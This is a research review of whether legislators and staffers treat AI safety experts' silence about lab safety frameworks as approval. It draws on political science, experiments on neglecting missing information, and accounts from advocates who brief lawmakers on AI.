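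Informants take more care if someone else is likely to verify what they say. That person must know the facts and have a reason to reveal them, as an opponent would. For example, a lab can answer an expert's claim that it skipped a test by producing the test, but if the expert says nothing, there is no claim to check.

Legislators can check more easily in some legislatures than in others. Lupia and McCubbins argued that members of Congress have the most rival sources of information, because the president, the two chambers and their committees compete to control the agenda. They ranked British backbenchers (members of Parliament who hold no government post) last, just behind their Japanese counterparts. By that reasoning, a British backbencher is less likely than a member of Congress to discover that silence about a government AI bill is misleading.

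Lupia and McCubbins also allow for a legislator who decides that an informant isn't worth listening to. In their model, this is equivalent to making it too burdensome for the informant to speak, so an office that ignores safety experts is no better informed than one they never contact. The theory thus has a place for the main rival to the endorsement reading, which is that officials don't notice the experts at all.

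### Critics who keep good news to themselves

An informant can also mislead by telling only part of the truth. Cameron and Gordon (2021), in *Fire Alarms and Democratic Accountability*, model a voter who judges a politician with help from a third party, whom they call a sentinel. A senator judging a lab faces a similar problem. A neutral sentinel passes on everything it knows, a challenger who wants the politician's job passes on only bad news, and an interested party, such as an activist group, reports whatever helps the policy it cares about.

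If the voter can't verify reports, only those from the neutral sentinel are useful. A challenger would allege a blunder whether or not there had been one, so the voter learns nothing from the allegation. Cameron and Gordon's example of an interested party is the civil engineers' trade association, which they say will always give American infrastructure a failing grade. An official who sees safety experts as an interested party too will discount any warning they give without proof.

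The same official could ignore safety experts when they complain and still find their silence reassuring. Cameron and Gordon note that, as in the disclosure models, silence from an interested party may be good news. But they also describe research by Beim, Hirsch and Kastellec on judges who dissent to alert a higher court. A judge with extreme views may dissent so often that the higher court stops listening. An official who has likewise stopped listening to safety experts won't notice when they go quiet.

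Silence is more informative if the challenger can prove its claims, though perhaps not by as much as one would expect. In the model, a highly competent politician always makes the right choice, and a less competent one does so with some probability, say 70%. Suppose the voter thinks the two types are equally likely, and the challenger can prove half of all mistakes. The challenger will then expose a less competent politician only 15% of the time, so silence should raise the voter's confidence that the politician is highly competent from 50% to 54%. Even if the challenger could prove every mistake, that confidence would rise to only 59%. Similarly, a careless lab may release a safe model by luck, so a lack of public criticism is only weak evidence that the lab is careful.

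Sentinels also affect the behaviour of the people they watch. If critics are more likely to prove a mistake when a politician acts than when the politician does nothing, a less competent politician facing a challenger may do nothing even when acting looks better. This happens when the first chance divided by the second is greater than q / (1 − q), where q is the probability that the politician's own judgement is right. If q is 0.6, critics need only be more than 1.5 times as likely to prove a mistake after action as after inaction. A legislator who leaves a lab's framework alone may therefore be avoiding blame, without having any belief about what the experts think.

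Cameron and Gordon found that this distortion disappears if the politician can prove successes, the challenger can prove failures and both have the same evidence. Labs and their critics rarely have the same evidence, since the labs run most of the tests.

### Votes that nobody contests

Members of Congress may not think about informants at all when a vote looks uncontroversial. For *Congressmen's Voting Decisions*, Kingdon studied how House members decide through long interviews with members, staff, lobbyists and others. He interviewed members in 1969 about particular votes they had recently cast, so they could still remember their decisions, though they may have made their reasoning sound tidier than it was.

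In Kingdon's model, a member of Congress first asks whether the issue is controversial. If it isn't, the member goes along with the prevailing view. If it is, the member considers the people whose opinions matter for that vote, such as constituents, trusted colleagues and party leaders. If they all agree, the member votes with them. The member has to weigh their views against one another only if they disagree.

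Silence from safety experts could help a bill pass as uncontroversial, but a member doesn't need to believe the experts like the bill to vote for it. A staffer who reports "no opposition" may be thinking of industry, unions and party leaders, and may never have considered safety experts. An expert's objection could make the bill controversial without changing the member's vote, if the member doesn't listen to that expert. Kingdon's model also covers only votes on the House floor, and a lab's framework or model release never comes to a vote.

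### What a lack of opposition means

How often researchers find policy issues uncontested depends on which issues they study. Baumgartner and Leech (2001) report that in an earlier survey by Walker, more than 70% of citizen groups and business groups said they at least sometimes faced opposition from other groups. Heinz and colleagues found conflict on all 80 of the issues they examined, but they had chosen major issues that journals covering Congress had already written about at length. Baumgartner and Leech used a representative sample of the issues that interested registered lobbyists. *The Structure of Opposition in Public Policy Debate* (Hojnacki 2004) reports that the median issue had 15 participants and that most issues involved little open conflict.

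Hojnacki warns against assuming that an issue with few participants has few opponents. About 25 organisations were active on abortion and more than twice as many on tax cuts, though abortion is no less contentious. She argues that researchers should ask who the opponents are, how many exist and whether they are active. They should also look for indifference and for obstacles such as a crowded congressional schedule.

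The 2004 paper sets out this framework and a plan for testing it, but gives no results on how often each kind of opposition occurs. Hojnacki planned to use more than 300 interviews with lobbyists, congressional staff and agency officials about roughly 100 issues. The research team picked lobbying organisations at random and asked each about the issue it had worked on most recently, however obscure. Interviewers asked about obstacles, which let people mention indifference as well as open hostility.

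One of Hojnacki's examples shows how a legislator could mistake silence for support. For several sessions, speech and hearing groups pressed Congress to require hearing tests for infants. Insurers saw that the proposal was making no progress and said nothing. When pilot projects won approval, the insurers and their allies began to object that the tests would be an unfunded federal mandate on the states.

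Hojnacki's explanation is that people who like things as they are avoid drawing attention to a proposal for change. A Cato Institute review of *Lobbying and Policy Change*, a later book from the same project, notes that defenders of existing policy often don't need to mobilise. Safety experts might ignore a lab-backed bill they expect to fail, then attack it as soon as it starts to advance. An official interpreting their earlier silence should ask whether the bill had any chance of passing at the time.

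Hojnacki also expects business groups to meet little organised opposition on many issues, because citizen groups lack the resources to follow them all. A small AI nonprofit may leave a lab's narrow amendment unopposed for the same reason.

### Alarms that fail

Legislators can safely wait for complaints only if people with a grievance complain. *Oversight, Accountability, and Constituency Ignorance* (Clinton and Tessin, 2008) found little sign that they do in congressional elections. During the 2000 campaigns, Clinton and Tessin asked nearly 13,000 people in 432 House districts how they would have voted on two prominent questions, impeaching President Clinton and normalising trade with China, and whether they knew how their representative had voted. If challengers and interest groups were sounding alarms, people should have known more in districts where the representative had voted against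 local opinion.

The difference was small. Strong challengers were no more likely to run against representatives who had defied their districts, and TV campaign ads hardly mentioned either vote. Challengers had an obvious interest in raising the issue, yet a voter who took their silence to mean that the representative had sided with the district could easily have been wrong. This is evidence against fire-alarm oversight by voters, though from only two votes. It is weaker evidence about legislators, whose staff follow policy for a living and hear from lobbyists every day.

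Even when someone sounds an alarm, legislators may not respond. Hall and Miler (2008), in *What Happens After the Alarm?*, interviewed lobbyists who fought over new federal limits on smog and soot in 1997. They argue that challenging an agency takes expertise and staff time that most legislators lack, so lobbyists supply both to members who already agree with them. The more lobbying these members received, the more they intervened. Health and environmental groups used this strategy successfully, but industry groups had an advantage that their campaign contributions didn't explain. Hall and Miler caution that a single case isn't conclusive.

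If they are right, a safety expert who publishes a criticism but does no follow-up work may get no response, even from a senator who read it and agreed, because nobody drafted the letter or the hearing questions. Inaction after an objection therefore doesn't prove that officials missed it.

Legislators also look for problems themselves. Congressional committees spend considerable resources monitoring agencies, according to MacDonald and McGrath (2016), and a committee that investigates on its own has less need to interpret silence. None of these political scientists asked legislators what they thought silent experts believed, and none studied AI. Their work suggests that officials would more naturally take silence to mean that nothing needs their attention than that experts approve of the labs, but it can't show how often officials draw either conclusion.

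Most of this research also concerns Congress, while states such as Illinois have been passing their own AI laws. Seifter (2018) found that state agencies are generally less transparent than federal ones and often lack the outside groups that monitor federal agencies. If few people are watching the agency that enforces a state's AI law, the state's legislators may hear no complaints even if enforcement is going badly.

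## Experiments and surveys on how people and legislators read missing signals

Laboratory experiments provide the most precise evidence on how people read silence, because researchers know exactly what a silent person is withholding and can measure how badly a listener misjudges it. Nobody can do that with a safety expert who says nothing about a bill. However, the participants in these experiments weren't officials. Political scientists have run surveys and experiments on legislators and staffers, but these mostly concern how officials respond when somebody does speak.

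### Too little suspicion of a silent company

Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, tested the disclosure models with a simple game. A sender had private information and chose whether to disclose it to a receiver, who then had to act. Senders disclosed good news and held back bad news, much as the models predict, but many receivers weren't suspicious enough of senders who disclosed nothing.

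Suppose the information is a number from 1 to 5, each equally likely, and the sender wants the receiver to guess high. If senders hide only 1s and 2s, the hidden numbers average 1.5. With no information, the receiver's best guess would be 3, so a receiver who sees nothing and guesses 2.5 has adjusted in the right direction but not far enough. That guess also gives senders a reason to keep hiding low numbers, because a sender with a 2 gets a higher guess by hiding it than by showing it.

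The senders in the experiment seem to have understood this. How much they withheld depended on what they expected receivers to do, and on average their expectations were accurate. Similarly, a lab has a reason to leave out a test result if it expects officials to ignore the omission.

An official who hears from a lab but not from its critics has two silences to interpret. The lab may have described its framework without publishing its test results, and the critics have not commented on either. If the official, like the receivers, reads too little into the lab's silence, they will judge the lab too favorably. But they may also read too little into the critics' silence, which would make them less reassured than they should be.

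In the earlier example of a critic who is informed 90% of the time, the critic's silence should raise the expected quality of a framework from 0.5 to 0.76, and the silence of an equally well-informed company should lower it to 0.24. An official who made only half of each adjustment would stop at 0.63 and 0.37. This official would be too generous to the lab when the company is silent, but would give the critic's silence too little weight, which is the opposite of the endorsement reading. However, Jin and colleagues studied senders who wanted to look good, so applying their result to critics is guesswork.

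Jin and colleagues found this lack of suspicion when receivers did not get repeated feedback, and officials get very little such feedback. To learn from a mistake about a lab's silence, a staffer would have to find out later what the lab had withheld, often enough to notice a pattern.

### Forgetting that anything is missing

Receivers in a disclosure game know that somebody has chosen not to tell them something. In *What You See Is All There Is*, Enke (2020) studied a problem in which the missing information is easier to forget. A computer drew six numbers at random from 50, 70, 90, 110, 130 and 150. Participants at the University of Bonn's economics laboratory estimated the average of the six and earned more for better estimates.

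Each participant first saw one of the numbers and guessed whether the average was above or below 100. The computer then showed them all the remaining numbers on the side they had guessed, and added numbers from the other side only if needed to make up three. Enke modeled this rule on news sources that leave out stories their audience wouldn't expect or like. Participants knew the rule and had to answer questions about it correctly before they could start.

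In one task, participants who had guessed "above 100" saw the numbers 150, 110, 150 and 110, which average 130. Two more numbers were missing, and both had to be below 100. Each could be 50, 70 or 90, so the best guess for each was 70. The right estimate was therefore (4 × 130 + 2 × 70) / 6, or 110. The 74 participants who had to account for the missing numbers themselves gave an average answer of 119. A control group of 38 had the same information but saw a 70 in place of each missing number. Their average answer was 110.

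Enke scored every answer on a scale where 0 means the participant fully allowed for the missing numbers and 1 means they averaged only the visible ones. Over eight tasks, participants who had to infer the missing numbers scored on average about 0.4 to 0.6 higher than the control group. This average is a little misleading, because 87% of those who stuck to a recognisable method either allowed for the missing numbers completely or ignored them completely.

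Another 75 participants first did six similar tasks, two at a time, and learned after each pair what the true averages had been and how much their answers would have earned. They then did the same eight tasks and showed no less neglect, even after this feedback. This is in some tension with Jin and colleagues' experiment, in which receivers went wrong without repeated feedback. Three rounds of feedback may not have been enough. It's also possible that participants learned their estimates were too high without learning why, and those who had forgotten the missing numbers may have blamed bad luck.

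Enke also tested whether people struggled with the arithmetic or never thought about the missing numbers. In one version, the computer hid four of eight numbers at random, so there was no bias to correct and the best guess for a missing number was 100. Many participants still averaged only the numbers they could see.

In another version, Enke varied how hard the visible numbers were to add up, while keeping every relevant missing number at 70. For example, some participants saw 150, 104, 148 and 114, while others saw 130 four times. Those with the harder sums ignored the missing numbers more often, perhaps because the arithmetic took up their attention. Finally, a short on-screen reminder to think about the numbers participants couldn't see cut this neglect by about half.

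A staffer who has a lab's announcement, its fact sheet and a friendly quote from a trade association, and who behaves like Enke's participants, will form a view by averaging these. If safety experts have criticised the framework in private, that view will be too favourable, which benefits the lab. But the staffer will have reached it without thinking of the experts at all, rather than by concluding that they approve. Enke's result therefore supports the rival explanation, that officials don't notice the silence, at least as well as it supports the endorsement reading.

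The reminder also makes it harder to study this question by asking officials. An interviewer who asks a staffer what it means that no safety expert has objected also reminds the staffer that safety experts exist. The staffer may sincerely answer "I suppose they're fine with it" without having thought so before the interview.

Barron, Huck and Jehiel (2024) found strong evidence of the same mistake in a less abstract setting. In *Everyday Econometricians*, participants made investments after learning how other people's had turned out, and neglected how those examples had been selected. The bias was worse when the other investors were more sophisticated. This makes sense if sophisticated investors avoid bad projects, because the results participants see are then better than those of a typical project. A staffer who judges labs only by the models they chose to release might make a similar error.

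Staffers might do better than Enke's participants, because they filter information for a living and have colleagues who may ask who else they have talked to. But staffers don't know which criticisms fail to reach the office, while the participants knew exactly how the computer chose what to show them. Rushing wasn't the only reason the participants went wrong. They spent an average of 48 seconds on each task, and those who took longer did only slightly better. If the extra time caused that improvement, a person would need about four more minutes per task to go from ignoring the missing numbers to fully allowing for them.

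### Guessing what unfamiliar groups think

Even officials who remember the experts may not know what those experts think. Voters who don't know a group's views tend to assume that it agrees with them. In October 2017, political scientists asked 3,178 Americans how liberal or conservative certain interest groups were. They asked each person about two of the 45 groups that had raised the most campaign money in 2016, which ought to be among the easiest to recognise.

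About 40% of the answers were "don't know", and another 15% were the midpoint of the scale. Respondents were only about 10 percentage points more likely to call a liberal group liberal than to call a conservative group liberal. Their own politics mattered more, with liberals most often placing the groups as liberal, moderates as moderate and conservatives as conservative, although everyone was rating the same groups.

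The researchers then ran two experiments with nearly 4,000 people each, one in 2018 and a preregistered replication in 2020. They showed people the score that a real interest group had given their own member of Congress and asked them to guess how the member had voted on several bills. The scores didn't make the guesses more accurate. Respondents instead took a high score as a sign that the member shared their own views. They also became more willing to re-elect a highly rated member, even when they disagreed with the group on policy. For example, someone who wants higher taxes on the rich might become more willing to re-elect a representative because an anti-tax group gave that representative a high score.

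Officials might do something similar with safety experts. A senator who likes a lab's framework and knows little about the experts could assume that they like it too, while a senator who distrusts the lab could assume that they share that distrust. The experts' silence would matter only because it left both senators without evidence of what the experts think.

If silence itself suggests approval, even the distrustful senator should think the experts are fairly comfortable. If officials instead project their own views onto the experts, only those who already favour the lab will think the experts support it. Silence would then do less political damage than the claim suggests, because it would mostly reassure people who had already made up their minds, though it could still make them overconfident.

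Officials surely know more about interest groups than voters do. A congressional aide can easily place the Chamber of Commerce on a left-right scale, but may never have heard of Encode or FAR.AI, and neither has an obvious place on that scale. The survey also shows how often people admit that they don't know, and a staffer who admits to not knowing what the AI safety community thinks hasn't mistaken its silence for approval.

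### Staffers and the people they don't hear from

A 2016 survey found that senior congressional staffers systematically misjudged the views of their own constituents, a large group they seldom hear from directly. Hertel-Fernandez, Mildenberger and Stokes asked chiefs of staff and legislative directors how many people in their state or district supported each of five policies, such as background checks for gun buyers. They received about a hundred replies and compared the answers with estimates from large opinion surveys.

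Part of the error was associated with the reliance on business and conservative groups described earlier. The staffers' own opinions also influenced their estimates, as voters' opinions had influenced their guesses about interest groups. Hertel-Fernandez and colleagues also described letters about a bill to the staffers, varying the sender. Staffers were more likely to see letters from businesses as representative of constituents than letters from constituents themselves.

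These staffers attributed opinions to people they hadn't heard from, relying on the views of people they had. By analogy, a staffer who hears about a safety framework only from the lab could assume that others, including experts, generally share the lab's opinion of it. This would be a version of the endorsement reading, although it would result mostly from the lab's presence and very little from the experts' silence.

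The analogy has obvious weaknesses. About nine in ten of the staffers contacted didn't reply, and those who did may be unusual. The survey also asked for an estimate, so it can't show how often staffers think about absent people unprompted. And an office has a strong reason to form some view of what its voters want, because the member's job depends on it, but no such reason to form a view about a few hundred AI researchers.

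### What an endorsement adds

If officials treated silence as approval, an explicit endorsement should make little difference, because they would already assume the group approved. Data from *Cue-Taking in Congress* allow a rough check. Box-Steffensmeier, Christenson and Craig collected 93,967 "Dear Colleague" letters from 1999 to 2010, which members of the House of Representatives send one another to drum up support. They identified 6,633 bills promoted in the letters and searched the letters for interest groups that endorsed those bills.

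Only 27% of the bills had letters that named a group. The researchers measured how well connected each group was by looking at which organisations had signed Supreme Court briefs together, and gave higher scores to groups linked to other well-connected groups. They then estimated how many members would cosponsor a bill, holding constant factors such as the sponsor's seniority and whether the bill was major.

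| Endorsements named in the letters | Predicted number of cosponsors |
|---|---|
| None | 33 |
| Only groups with no connections | 33 |
| One moderately well-connected group, such as the Anti-Defamation League | 38 |
| One of the best-connected groups, such as Planned Parenthood | 51 |

A bill would need 61 endorsements from groups of average standing to match the effect of one from Planned Parenthood. Members therefore seem to treat a prominent group's endorsement very differently from its silence. One legislative director told the researchers that an industry's backing was "the easiest way to get cosponsors". Offices would have little reason to seek endorsements if their colleagues treated a group's silence as support.

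Staffers also learn that silence can mean several things when they seek a group's endorsement. An office has to send the group the draft, wait for comments and perhaps change the text. Box-Steffensmeier and colleagues note that a group may decide not to oppose the bill but still not endorse it, and that groups reserve their names for things they strongly support. They also explain that the American Farm Bureau might stay out of a dispute over a bill that helps farmers in one region and hurts those in another, because the national organisation would have to take sides among its own members. A staffer who has seen this happen has some practice reading a group's silence as a sign of division.

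This is only indirect evidence against the endorsement reading. The study is observational, so prominent groups may have picked bills that were going to attract cosponsors anyway. Endorsements also often come with lobbying, and members may respond to that or to the hope of political support from the group. A member could believe a silent group approves of a bill and still see more advantage in one the group has publicly backed.

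More importantly, the researchers studied what happens when a group supports a bill, while the claim about safety experts is about what happens when they don't oppose one. The researchers left out the roughly 2% of letters that opposed legislation, most of which were sent just before a floor vote. So their data can't show whether a well-connected group's objection reduces the number of cosponsors a bill gets, or whether members are reassured when no objection arrives.

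A group's connections mattered less later in the legislative process, with no clear direct effect on whether a bill got out of committee or passed the House. The numbers of endorsing groups and cosponsors did matter for passage. Box-Steffensmeier and colleagues think that by then members have fewer bills to consider, more people lobbying them and more to lose from a mistake. If the same is true of silence, officials are most likely to rely on a shortcut such as "nobody has complained" when a bill is new, before most experts have read it.

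Many other things compete for a staffer's attention. By 2009–10, House members were sending 112 of the letters per legislative day. The House's professional staff fell from 11,537 in 1985 to 7,703 in 2015. In a 2016 survey cited by Box-Steffensmeier and colleagues, only 6% of senior staffers were satisfied that members had enough time and resources to understand legislation. Enke's participants forgot about the missing numbers more often when the visible ones were harder to add up, and a House office has much more information to process than the four numbers in that experiment.

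### Politicians and the groups they side with

An endorsement's effect on a politician may depend on who gives it. Rasmussen and Otjes (2024), in *Responding to whom?*, sent a survey to all 11,889 elected politicians in Denmark and the Netherlands, from members of parliament to local councillors, and received 2,994 responses. They described a land-use proposal, varied the stated positions of the public and different interest groups, and asked politicians how they would vote. Because they assigned these positions experimentally, they could separate the effect of a group's position from the effect of the proposal's popularity, which the study of Dear Colleague letters couldn't do.

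Public opinion had a strong effect. The positions of interest groups had a weaker effect, which wasn't statistically significant in every analysis. Left-wing politicians were the most responsive, specifically to environmental groups. Business groups influenced right-wing politicians less than that pattern would suggest.

If politicians respond to AI safety experts in the same selective way, an expert's silence will matter mainly to officials who feel some affinity with the experts, since other officials wouldn't care what the experts said anyway. It is unclear which officials would feel that affinity. Environmental groups' natural allies are on the left in both countries, but American groups that want AI regulation include Common Cause and the Institute for Family Studies, which few people would place on the same political side.

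Rasmussen and Otjes also cite earlier research on how politicians and their staff treat people they disagree with. Butler and Dynes found that politicians discount the opinions of citizens who disagree with them, reasoning that those citizens are less informed. Furnas and colleagues found that US congressional staff are more likely to side with think tanks that share their ideology, and to use evidence from them. An official who dislikes regulation might therefore dismiss an expert's objection as ignorant or partisan. The same official could still mention the absence of objections when it was convenient, because people who reason towards a conclusion they already favour may treat evidence inconsistently.

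Danish and Dutch land use differs greatly from American AI policy. Most local councillors know enough about zoning to form a view without help, while few legislators could judge a lab's bioweapons tests, so legislators might lean on experts more heavily. Rasmussen and Otjes also measured how politicians said they would vote, not what they believed about the groups. A politician who votes for a proposal that environmentalists haven't opposed might think the environmentalists approve of it, or might not be thinking of them at all.

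### Legislators and AI

At least one large experiment has tested how American legislators respond to information about AI. For *Narratives and expert information in agenda-setting* (2023), Daniel Schiff and Kaylyn Jackson Schiff worked with a think tank to email more than 7,000 state legislators about AI policy. Some emails emphasised expert information and others told a story. The researchers tracked whether legislators engaged with the material, for example by clicking on a link, and found that stories worked about as well as expert information.

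This suggests that legislators have no special interest in expert information, even on a technical subject where they have good reason to want it. It also shows that an unsolicited email can reach them, which is weak evidence against the idea that they ignore experts. But clicking on a link takes much less attention than keeping track of what experts have said about a framework, and noticing that experts have said nothing takes even more. Every legislator in the experiment received a message, so the results can't show what they would have concluded if they hadn't received one.

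### The experiment nobody has run

No published study, including any from 2025 or 2026, appears to have varied whether experts objected to an AI policy and then measured what officials believed the experts thought. Existing experiments show that people misread missing information and that officials misjudge people they don't hear from, but not whether officials take safety experts' silence as approval.

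A simple experiment could directly test whether policymakers read silence as approval. Researchers could randomly assign officials to three groups. The first would read only a short description of a lab's safety framework. The second would also read that no AI safety expert had publicly objected to it, and the third that several had. Everyone would then estimate what share of safety experts approve of the framework, with "don't know" as an option, and say whether it needs more of their attention.

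The comparison between the first two groups would matter most because of Enke's finding about reminders. Officials who habitually treat silence as approval should give high estimates even when nobody has mentioned experts. If officials mostly answer "don't know" and become confident only after reading that no expert has objected, they can make the inference but probably don't make it unprompted. In that case, a lobbyist who points out the lack of objections would do more harm than the silence alone.

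The third group would help separate the endorsement reading from the no-alarm reading by showing whether news of objections mainly lowers officials' estimates of expert approval or mainly makes them want to look into the framework. Researchers could also ask officials beforehand what they think of the lab, to see whether they assume the experts share their opinion.

Finding enough officials is harder. Researchers would need about 390 people per group, or roughly 1,170 in all, to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 50% to 60% in the share who think most experts approve. Congress has 535 voting members, so even if every office's chief of staff and legislative director took part, there would be only 1,070 participants. State legislatures have more than 7,000 members, and if a quarter replied, the same rate as among the Danish and Dutch politicians, the sample would be large enough. But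 state legislators would be poor substitutes for the federal staffers who handle AI bills full time.

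## Accounts from people who brief officials about AI

No one has run that experiment yet, so the most direct evidence comes from people who brief officials about AI and later describe what they heard. A few say officials had drawn conclusions from what experts weren't saying, though not necessarily that the experts approved. Others met officials who knew so little about AI that they could hardly have noticed a silence.

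### Campaigners who heard that the experts disagreed with them

In 2023, Connor Leahy and Gabriel Alfour published an article attacking experts who stay quiet. They had discussed pauses and moratoriums with politicians, investors, business peers and members of the AI safety community, and reported being told "many times" that they were a minority voice and that most of the community disagreed with stopping AI development. They also kept hearing that there was an acceptable way to continue building more powerful models.

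A politician who said this would have come close to treating silence as approval, by attributing to experts a view that many of them, according to Leahy and Gabe, didn't hold. But Leahy and Gabe don't say who made the remark or in how many meetings, and an investor's impression of the safety community doesn't show what officials think. They do list politicians among the people the community has confused by seeming "ok with scaling".

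Besides silence about responsible scaling policies (RSPs), Leahy and Gabe objected to how Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had used his company's RSP to portray a moratorium as extreme. They considered the researcher Paul Christiano's silence the most conspicuous, because they thought labs were using his work on RSPs to make further scaling look safe.

One reader objected to the charge of dishonesty with an example about wages. Someone who wants a $20 minimum wage can honestly campaign for $15 because it is more likely to pass. A politician who concludes from this that the campaigner opposes $20 has read too much into a statement.

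The people who corrected Leahy and Gabe may also have been right. When other advocates asked lab staff in 2025 to support a ban publicly, several did, but others replied that they opposed one. If most of the community opposed an immediate halt in 2023, a politician who said so described its opinion accurately, however they had learned of it.

### Officials who doubt that lab staff mean it

Nate Soares gives a clearer report of officials noticing what AI lab staff don't say. Soares is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that campaigns against building superintelligence (AI far more capable than people). In an online discussion in 2025, he distinguished lab staff who say that AI is very risky from those who beg governments to shut down every lab, including their own. He argued that staff who believe the risk is extreme should be begging for a shutdown,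 so it is conspicuous that they aren't. He added that he had heard this sort of response from "multiple elected officials".

These officials had noticed that experts weren't saying something, which is evidence that officials sometimes notice such omissions. But they inferred that the experts doubted the danger, not that they approved of the labs. Soares implied that people in policy circles readily dismiss lab staff's warnings by saying that the staff don't really believe them and would behave differently if they did.

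If an official mistakenly assumes that an expert approves, the expert could correct this by criticising the framework in public. An official who doubts the expert's sincerity might dismiss the same criticism because the expert still works at the lab, so experts would need to address these doubts in a different way.

Soares's own view is closer to the claim. He thinks researchers who talk cheerfully about technical work give listeners the impression that scientists have the situation under control and find the race between labs acceptable, and he refers to the "implicit approval" of alignment researchers. But this is his own judgement about audiences, and he doesn't attribute it to any official he has met.

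Soares sees the same problem in modest proposals. MIRI's *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* says that SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, would have required AI companies to file annual safety reports. Soares argues there that politicians took the bill for ordinary regulation of a promising industry, since people who expected everyone to die would hardly ask for annual reports. A friend of his who helped draft the bill concluded instead that a milder version might have passed. Soares concedes that the episode fits both views.

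At least one official heard experts raise a fairly mild concern about AI and evidently didn't infer that there was nothing worse to worry about. In *Isn't it smarter to avoid talking about extinction?*, Soares describes a dinner at which people concerned about AI brought up AI-assisted terrorism. An elected official at the table replied that their own fears were much worse, and that a superintelligence capable of wiping out humanity could arrive within three years.

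Soares says he can't share all the details of such dinners. Some people have suggested to him that elected officials tell supporters what they want to hear. If so, an official's remarks over dinner are weak evidence of what the official believes. According to MIRI's article, some members of Congress praised his forthcoming book in private, but none would yet endorse it publicly. Politicians who keep their own fears quiet have a personal reason to know that people can stay silent without approving.

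Another advocate in the 2025 discussion claimed, on "very good authority", that some politicians respond to expert warnings by asking whether the experts support stopping or just want more money for their work. This claim is second-hand and anonymous. If it is accurate, those politicians hadn't settled on any interpretation of the experts' silence and were sensible to ask.

### Whether a few more voices would matter

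Neel Nanda, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, doubted that officials would notice if more lab staff spoke up. In his reply to Soares, he said that some people already call the race madness while others say it isn't, and that a few more names on one side wouldn't change this. He argued that even if half of all safety staff at the labs publicly went further than their employers, many of the rest would sincerely disagree, and the result would still be a mess of conflicting opinions. He added that Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate who left Google to warn about AI, was already saying such things. He said he would be shocked if more than 50 lab employees, out of thousands, could be persuaded to ask for a shutdown.

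If Nanda is right, officials believe that experts are divided and learn almost nothing from one more expert's silence. That would weaken the claim that they read silence as approval, and speaking out would achieve little. But Nanda based this on his sense of the debate rather than on meetings with officials, and he asked Soares to say more about Soares's own meetings.

Soares agreed that it might be hard to find more than 50 people. He thought even 12 respected researchers at a single lab could make it easier for their colleagues, and eventually the lab's leaders, to speak. He expected opinion to shift inside labs sooner than in policy circles, where the dismissals were already in place. His answer therefore depends on slow change within labs and mostly doesn't address Nanda's doubt about the direct effect on officials.

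Events have since tested part of this. Far more than 50 lab employees, including Amodei, signed the July 2026 letter calling for tools to slow automated AI development, as Willison (2026) noted, but the letter didn't ask the US government to shut the labs down. OpenAI helped word the letter, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), so its staff risked less by signing than Nanda had in mind. Officials could still see disagreement two months later, when ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026) reported a split over whether to coordinate a slowdown.

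### British parliamentarians

ControlAI, a campaign group that wants to prohibit superintelligence, has published much more detail about its meetings. In *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, Leticia García Martínez describes briefings she gave between late 2024 and May 2025. Roughly a third of the parliamentarians she briefed sat in the House of Commons, a third in the House of Lords, and a third in the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. She also held eight meetings with only staff.

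She estimates that 80–85% of the parliamentarians were only somewhat familiar with AI, mostly from occasionally using a chatbot for simple tasks such as drafting a speech. Their staff knew slightly more, but an MP typically has three to five staffers, many of them busy with constituents' problems. One staffer told her that ChatGPT was only good for chicken recipes, and not very good ones. Someone with that view seems unlikely to wonder why no safety expert had commented on a lab's testing policy.

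García Martínez usually shows parliamentarians a 2023 statement in which prominent scientists and lab executives warned of extinction from AI. Some were surprised to see who had signed it. Their surprise could mean that they had taken experts' silence as approval, or just that they didn't know what experts thought. But they had missed one of the most prominent warnings the field had ever issued, at least a year after it appeared. People who miss such a prominent warning are unlikely to notice when experts don't raise a lesser objection.

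The doubts she describes also don't depend on expert silence. Some parliamentarians suspected technology executives of exaggerating AI's power to attract investment. Others felt that a society unable to remove harmful videos from the internet had no hope of controlling superintelligence. One said that if a company's AI posed unacceptable risks, "the board will stop it". This parliamentarian was reassured about the labs and left them alone, which fits the claim, but trusted company directors and never mentioned safety experts.

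Parliamentarians are polite, so García Martínez discounts their compliments and pays attention to what they do. One in three of those she met publicly supported ControlAI's campaign, which acknowledges the concern about extinction and calls for binding regulation of the most powerful AI systems. In a sequel, she recalls that several MPs and staffers had told the group nobody would sign a statement containing the word "extinction". That so many signed after a short briefing suggests they had no firm opinion beforehand, since a firm belief that experts approved of the labs would presumably have been harder to change.

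The sequel, García Martínez's *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, covers 140 introductory briefings up to February 2026, all but 14 of them with parliamentarians in person. She found the first ten or so supporters the hardest to win. After 40 or 50 had signed, they began introducing their colleagues, and support spread with less effort.

By May 2026 the campaign had 125 supporters from more than 160 meetings, according to lgonza and a co-author, who belong to a volunteer group that works with ControlAI. About 48.5% of the politicians who weren't already supporters before their meeting signed. Even if all 160 meetings had been with such politicians, that rate would account for only about 78 signatures, so many of the other supporters must have signed without a briefing. The co-authors attribute 5 to 10 signatures to emails from constituents. Colleagues probably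 persuaded some of the rest, which would fit Kingdon's finding that members of Congress rely on trusted colleagues in their own chamber. A parliamentarian who is unsure about AI may look first at what other parliamentarians have signed, and only much later, if at all, at what experts haven't said.

### Congressional staffers

U.S. congressional offices seemed no better informed in 2023. In *Speaking to Congressional staffers about AI risk*, Orpheus and hath discuss the 50 to 70 meetings that Orpheus held with staffers that May and June while working with the Center for AI Safety. Most of the staffers were legislative assistants or correspondents, who rank below an office's legislative director. They asked basic questions, such as how many companies were building the most advanced models. Orpheus concluded that Congress had no ready-made opinions about AI policy and that few staffers had strong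 views about AI's risks.

These staffers couldn't have misread silence about safety frameworks, because Anthropic didn't publish the first one until that September. The meetings show only that most offices started with very little knowledge of the field. People in the field hadn't made much effort to reach them either. Of the 10 to 20 AI governance specialists Orpheus consulted before the trip, the vast majority had never spoken to a congressional staffer.

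Many staffers readily accepted that AI could threaten global security, and some brought up Skynet, the hostile computer network in the *Terminator* films. They still had no plans to work on the problem. Orpheus summarises a common attitude as relief that someone else was thinking about it. Staffers felt this relief because they knew experts were worried, rather than because they thought experts were satisfied, so experts who spoke out more might encourage it.

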